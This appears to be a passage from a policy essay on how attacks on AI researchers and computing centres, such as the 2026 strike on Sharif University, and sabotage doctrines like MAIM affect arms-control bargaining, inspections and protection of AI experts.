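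The accusation did not stop Iran from signing its memorandum with the United States on 18 June 2026, three days after Ramazani's article appeared. The government had been more careful than its broadcaster and was pursuing the case through the two countries' embassies. It also helped that suspicion fell mainly on Israel rather than the United States. If a Chinese AI researcher died mysteriously in the United States during talks between Washington and Beijing, there would be no obvious third country to blame. A prompt public account of the death would then be much more useful than a denial.

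### The bombing of a computing centre

The nearest thing to a documented attack on a country's AI work was an air strike on the computing centre of Sharif University of Technology in Tehran on 6 April 2026. The strike destroyed the centre, along with servers and research data collected over decades, according to an open letter from the university (Sharif University of Technology, 2026). The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026) reported that the centre supported Iran's AI platform. Nobody at the university died, because classes had moved online.

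Sharif University's president thought the attackers wanted to hold back Iran's progress, including its work on AI. That may be right, but Israel had said only that it would attack alleged military infrastructure in universities. Al Jazeera's *Top university says US-Israel attack targeted Iran's progress, AI learning* found no official American or Israeli explanation for the attacks on Iran's main universities. Sharif was also under sanctions for alleged military and nuclear links, so it might have been attacked even if it had done no AI work.

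The loss of the computing centre had no visible effect on diplomacy. A ceasefire came two days later, after more than five weeks of war, but there is no reason to think the loss hastened or delayed it.

The university's letter suggests that the bombs destroyed some of Iran's knowledge, although the country's first vice president said they could not, in remarks quoted by The Boston Globe's *Iranians condemn strike on a top university* (2026). The bombs may also have frightened people. By May, academics were debating whether Iranian universities should give up fields that might attract another attack. Times Higher Education's *Universities are not military targets* (2026) rejects that suggestion because it puts the burden on the victims. In *As Iran shows, dual-use research risks making campuses military targets*, Ramezani (2026) sees a collapse of the idea that universities stay out of war.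 Avoiding dangerous subjects is harder in AI than in nuclear physics because the same methods serve hospitals, telephone networks and armies.

### MAIM and the threat of sabotage

The best-known proposal for how states might hold back one another's AI programmes is also mainly about machines. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, no state dares to bid for sole control of superintelligence because its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, much as no nuclear power dares to strike first because the other side would strike back. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

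Hendrycks and colleagues describe sabotage ranging from covert operations that spoil a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) to physical attacks on data centres. They do not propose killing researchers, but they do discuss insiders whom a rival might recruit or blackmail. Blackmailing a rival's engineers into stopping work would come close to targeting scientists. They also want governments to build AI infrastructure far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and to make immigration easier for AI scientists. Hiring experts away worked, at least in part, with the German rocket scientists in Egypt.

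A stable version of MAIM would contain a good part of an arms agreement, since it calls for each side to explain its escalation ladder to the other in advance and for transparency into data centres. A government that let its rival look inside its data centres would take a real step towards a negotiated outcome, but it would also show the rival where to strike. Iran raised this sort of objection in November 2026, when it refused to discuss monitoring while Trump was threatening its nuclear facilities.

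The trigger for sabotage is also unclear. Inspectors can measure uranium enrichment, and governments know roughly what 60% and 90% mean. There is no similar scale for a "bid for dominance", and AI companies regularly train larger models for commercial reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues list setting thresholds among the problems that have no purely technical solution. If a state can't tell which of its projects will provoke an attack, it can't avoid one through restraint, so the threat lacks the assurance that Pauly thinks coercion needs.

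MAIM relies on sabotage being so cheap and effective that rivals never bid for AI dominance. Schram accepted that this was possible but thought few states could achieve it. In Schram's model, sabotage that is good but falls short of this standard may embolden a rival to invest more. Which case applies depends on how well states can protect their data centres, and they have strong reasons to improve that protection. Keeping copies of a model in several places would already make sabotage much less effective.

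Secrecy can also keep an attack from leading to a settlement. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised it. In the bargaining model, an attack makes a deal possible by changing what both sides expect from a war. A rival that does not know it has become weaker will not lower its demands. The attacker could reveal the sabotage, but then the rival would repair the damage.

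### What a race does to the chance of a deal

Rendall and colleagues think the United States should not try to win a race to superintelligence. They warn that a rival could overtake it, that the race could start a war, and that humans could lose control of what they build. They think China does not yet seem determined to race, so American policy could provoke a race that might otherwise not happen. Threats of sabotage might also provoke one, since a government that expects attacks on its AI projects has a reason to hide them and speed them up.

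The larger the expected shift in power, the more of it an attack must undo to make a deal possible. In the worked example from the bargaining model, where the declining state's later chance of winning a war fell to 0.3, an attack had to undo more than a third of the shift. If superintelligence would cut that chance to 0.05, the attack would have to undo more than three-fifths. Killing a few researchers in a field this large could hardly do that.

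James Fearon, whose work on commitment problems informs the model, doubts that the shift in power would be so large. Some analysts fear that superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles or shoot down everything they launch. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon, in a 2025 RAND volume, argued that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. In the worked example, the declining state prefers a deal without any attack if its later chance of winning stays at or above 0.40. If nuclear weapons would keep it there, the state has no need for sabotage. Others maintain that spies would soon copy any advantage, which would also limit the shift.

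Even if Fearon is right, governments might not believe him. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike aircraft or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same systems and each conclude that it was ahead, or that it was about to fall hopelessly behind. This is a severe form of the private information problem, and it makes agreement harder even if the true balance is stable. Rendall and colleagues also mention suggestions that advanced AI could eventually monitor arms agreements, correct misjudgements and let states make binding commitments, which would deal with the commitment problem directly. But negotiators would need to reach an agreement before they could rely on any of this.

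The danger of losing control of AI gives both sides a reason to want limits that has no real equivalent in the weapons cases, since nobody feared that Egypt's rockets would launch themselves. If both governments in the worked example believed that racing carried a one-in-five chance of losing everything in the second period, avoiding that risk would be worth 0.2 to them together. That is twice the 0.1 advantage that a deal had over war after a successful attack. An agreement on AI could then survive more anger than one on missiles or uranium. However, both governments have to believe in the danger, and Trump's stated view is that whoever wins AI wins.

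Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argued in an earlier paper, *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), that cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, could replace racing. Combining the two seems the most promising use of threats, provided states agree on limits first and keep sabotage for serious breaches, so that a government that complies has little to fear. If sabotage comes first, as it did in Iran, the target has to negotiate without knowing whether an agreement will protect it.

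### How AI differs from a nuclear programme

Most of the differences between the two fields make an attack on AI researchers less useful than an attack on weapons scientists, but no less damaging to talks.

Nuclear scientists usually work for a state on a weapon, while AI experts mostly work for private companies on products that armies may also use. Frazier (2025), in *Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?*, acknowledges this difference but thinks that a small group of AI experts is valuable enough to be a strategic target. He cites reports that Meta offered staff at a rival company bonuses of $100 million. Such offers show what a researcher is worth to a company, but much less about what a country would lose, because a researcher who changes employers moves an advantage from one American company to another. If a researcher dies, competitors will keep working on the same problems,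 and in the bargaining model an attack that changes so little does not make a deal possible.

Private employment of AI researchers also complicates any settlement. Iran's government controlled the enrichment plants when it agreed to stop enriching uranium to 20%. A government that signs an AI agreement has to bind companies that may be richer than some states and may want to continue the restricted work. After an attack, negotiators would have to persuade those companies and their staff as well as the government.

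Published methods further weaken the case for an attack. A successor can read much of what a dead researcher knew, and a country that is behind can catch up, so the shift in power that might cause a war is smaller. This is less true of the leading companies, which protect their best algorithms as trade secrets. Sanctions can also cut a country off from foreign expertise. Sharif's president said that no country had been willing to share its AI expertise with Iran, so Iranians had to do all the research themselves. Such a programme may depend more on particular people.

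AI knowledge is also stored in code and in model weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. A trained model keeps working even if everyone who built it dies. AI companies do have people with the kind of unwritten knowledge that Wellerstein described, especially about running very large training runs, but more of what they know ends up in a form that others can copy. This makes it harder for negotiators to agree on limits that can be verified. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but a state that promises to delete a model can keep a copy on a few disks. That difficulty may be why many proposals for limits focus on chips, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare to uranium because states can track them.

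AI systems also do a growing share of AI research. Rendall and colleagues say that coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, now play a crucial role in AI engineering, and think this may be the start of a cycle in which AI improves AI. As these systems do more of the work, losing a researcher slows a programme less, so killing researchers would do less to prevent a shift in power. The shift could also come faster, which would make the commitment problem worse and leave diplomats less time.

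The United States and China also differ from Egypt, Iraq and Iran in having nuclear weapons, which none of those three had when Israel attacked or allegedly attacked their scientists. If retaliation raised each side's cost of the attack in the worked example from 0.05 to 0.2, a deal would become possible only if the attack raised the later chance of winning to 0.60, undoing three-quarters of the expected shift. The attacker would also risk retaliation beyond that level.

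Finally, no inspection system for AI exists, so an attack could not cause inspectors to lose access, which was the most measurable harm in the Iranian cases. The harm would be harder to see and possibly larger. The IAEA had decades of dealings with Iran to rely on when trust collapsed, but governments designing the first AI inspections would have no such history, and a killing at that stage might prevent the inspections from ever starting.

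### What an agreement would need from researchers

Inspectors could count chips and measure how much electricity a data centre uses. But to learn what a training run was for, or whether a company had found a way to get the same result with fewer chips, they would have to talk to the people who did the work. Access to such people already matters a great deal to nuclear inspectors, as Tobey argued, and it could well matter more for AI, since there is less physical material to measure.

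After a killing, researchers might well refuse to be interviewed by inspectors, and their governments might support them, much as Iran made its scientists' safety a condition for inspections in 2025. An AI inspectorate could reduce this problem by interviewing people under code names and never publishing their identities. It would need these rules from the start, because introducing them after an attack would look like an admission that it had leaked names.

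Employees might also be outsiders' only source of information about a secret project. Reporting it would mean defying their employer and perhaps their government, and the nuclear precedent is discouraging. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, told a British newspaper about the country's nuclear weapons in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. Fear of a foreign attack would make such reporting even harder. Companies would tell fewer people about sensitive work and watch them more closely, and a researcher who passed information to foreign inspectors could look like an accomplice in a colleague's killing.

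Fear of capture already affects travel. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers to avoid the United States, partly because they might reveal secrets and partly because Washington might detain them and use them as a bargaining chip. Capture is a form of targeting, though a less extreme one than murder. The fear has some basis. Frazier cites Hoover Institution research finding that about a quarter of the roughly 200 researchers behind the Chinese company DeepSeek had spent time at American institutions. He reasons that the United States could have delayed DeepSeek by monitoring those 50 or so people and impeding their return to China. He adds that he is not endorsing this, but the passage might still worry a Chinese official who read it.

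The same 50 people would be among the most useful if the two countries ever negotiated. They know how American laboratories work and have former colleagues there. Salehi and Moniz had a similar connection when they worked out the technical terms of the JCPOA. Keeping such people at home protects them and the secrets they know, but leaves diplomats with fewer people who can explain what their country would give up by accepting a proposed limit.

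Unofficial meetings between Chinese and Western scientists have continued. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval. Participants in such meetings can't commit their governments, but they can learn which limits the other side's experts take seriously, which matters when official talks are limited. An attack would probably disrupt these meetings before most other things, because attendance is voluntary and a worried spouse or employer is enough to stop someone from going. Similarly, the SESAME research centre lost two of its Iranian contacts in the killings of 2010, while the nuclear talks went on.

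### Frazier's proposal for protecting AI experts

Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, wrote his proposal shortly after Israel killed the Iranian scientists in June 2025. He argues that the United States guards the computing power, data, algorithms and energy that AI needs but has no clear strategy for protecting the experts. Some company leaders already have bodyguards, but less prominent researchers and those at poorer companies may have no protection.

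The most intrusive of his three options is a voluntary scheme modelled on witness protection, in which the government might help a researcher move to a city with stronger policing. He estimates that witness protection costs a little more than $80,000 per person a year, so covering 1,000 people would cost about $80 million a year, which is small compared with what companies pay them. He admits that protecting people who won't live anonymously would cost more, and that gathering experts in a few cities might make them easier to find.

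The government could also subsidise companies that protect their own staff. Frazier thinks this raises far fewer concerns about civil liberties, and companies might compete for researchers by offering better security. But the security staff who look for foreign threats would work for the employer a whistleblower might need to report.

His most modest option is a channel through which companies would tell the FBI, the Secret Service and the Department of Homeland Security about planned foreign trips, worrying messages and suspicious activity. It would be cheap and might well prevent an attack. But it would also give security agencies a record of which American researchers planned to meet Chinese ones. Some Americans would stop going to these meetings, and Chinese participants might assume that those who still came were reporting to the agencies.

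Frazier concludes that an expert's own government may be a greater threat than any adversary. His example is Nikolai Vavilov, a Soviet geneticist who travelled the world to study crops. The Soviet government began keeping a record of his activities in 1929 because it feared he was conspiring with its opponents, and it arrested him in 1940. Frazier wants transparency, clear accountability and advice from a civil liberties board, but he leaves open which people and companies would qualify. That question is difficult because answering it would produce a list of the country's most important AI researchers, which a foreign intelligence service would want to obtain.

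State protection might also change how rivals see AI researchers. The legal argument over the killings of 2025 was largely about how closely the dead men were tied to the military. A researcher who lives under federal guard and clears her travel with the FBI looks more like a weapons scientist than she did before, even if she works on translation software. Frazier's suggestion that governments clarify when international law protects AI experts would help, and so would the subsidies, which leave researchers under civilian control.

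Governments could also promise not to attack one another's researchers. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992, through several crises. A similar promise about researchers should not involve exchanging lists of names. It would be hard to enforce, since a state could kill a researcher and deny it, but governments would give up almost nothing by making it. The United States and China could make this promise before they agreed on anything else about AI.
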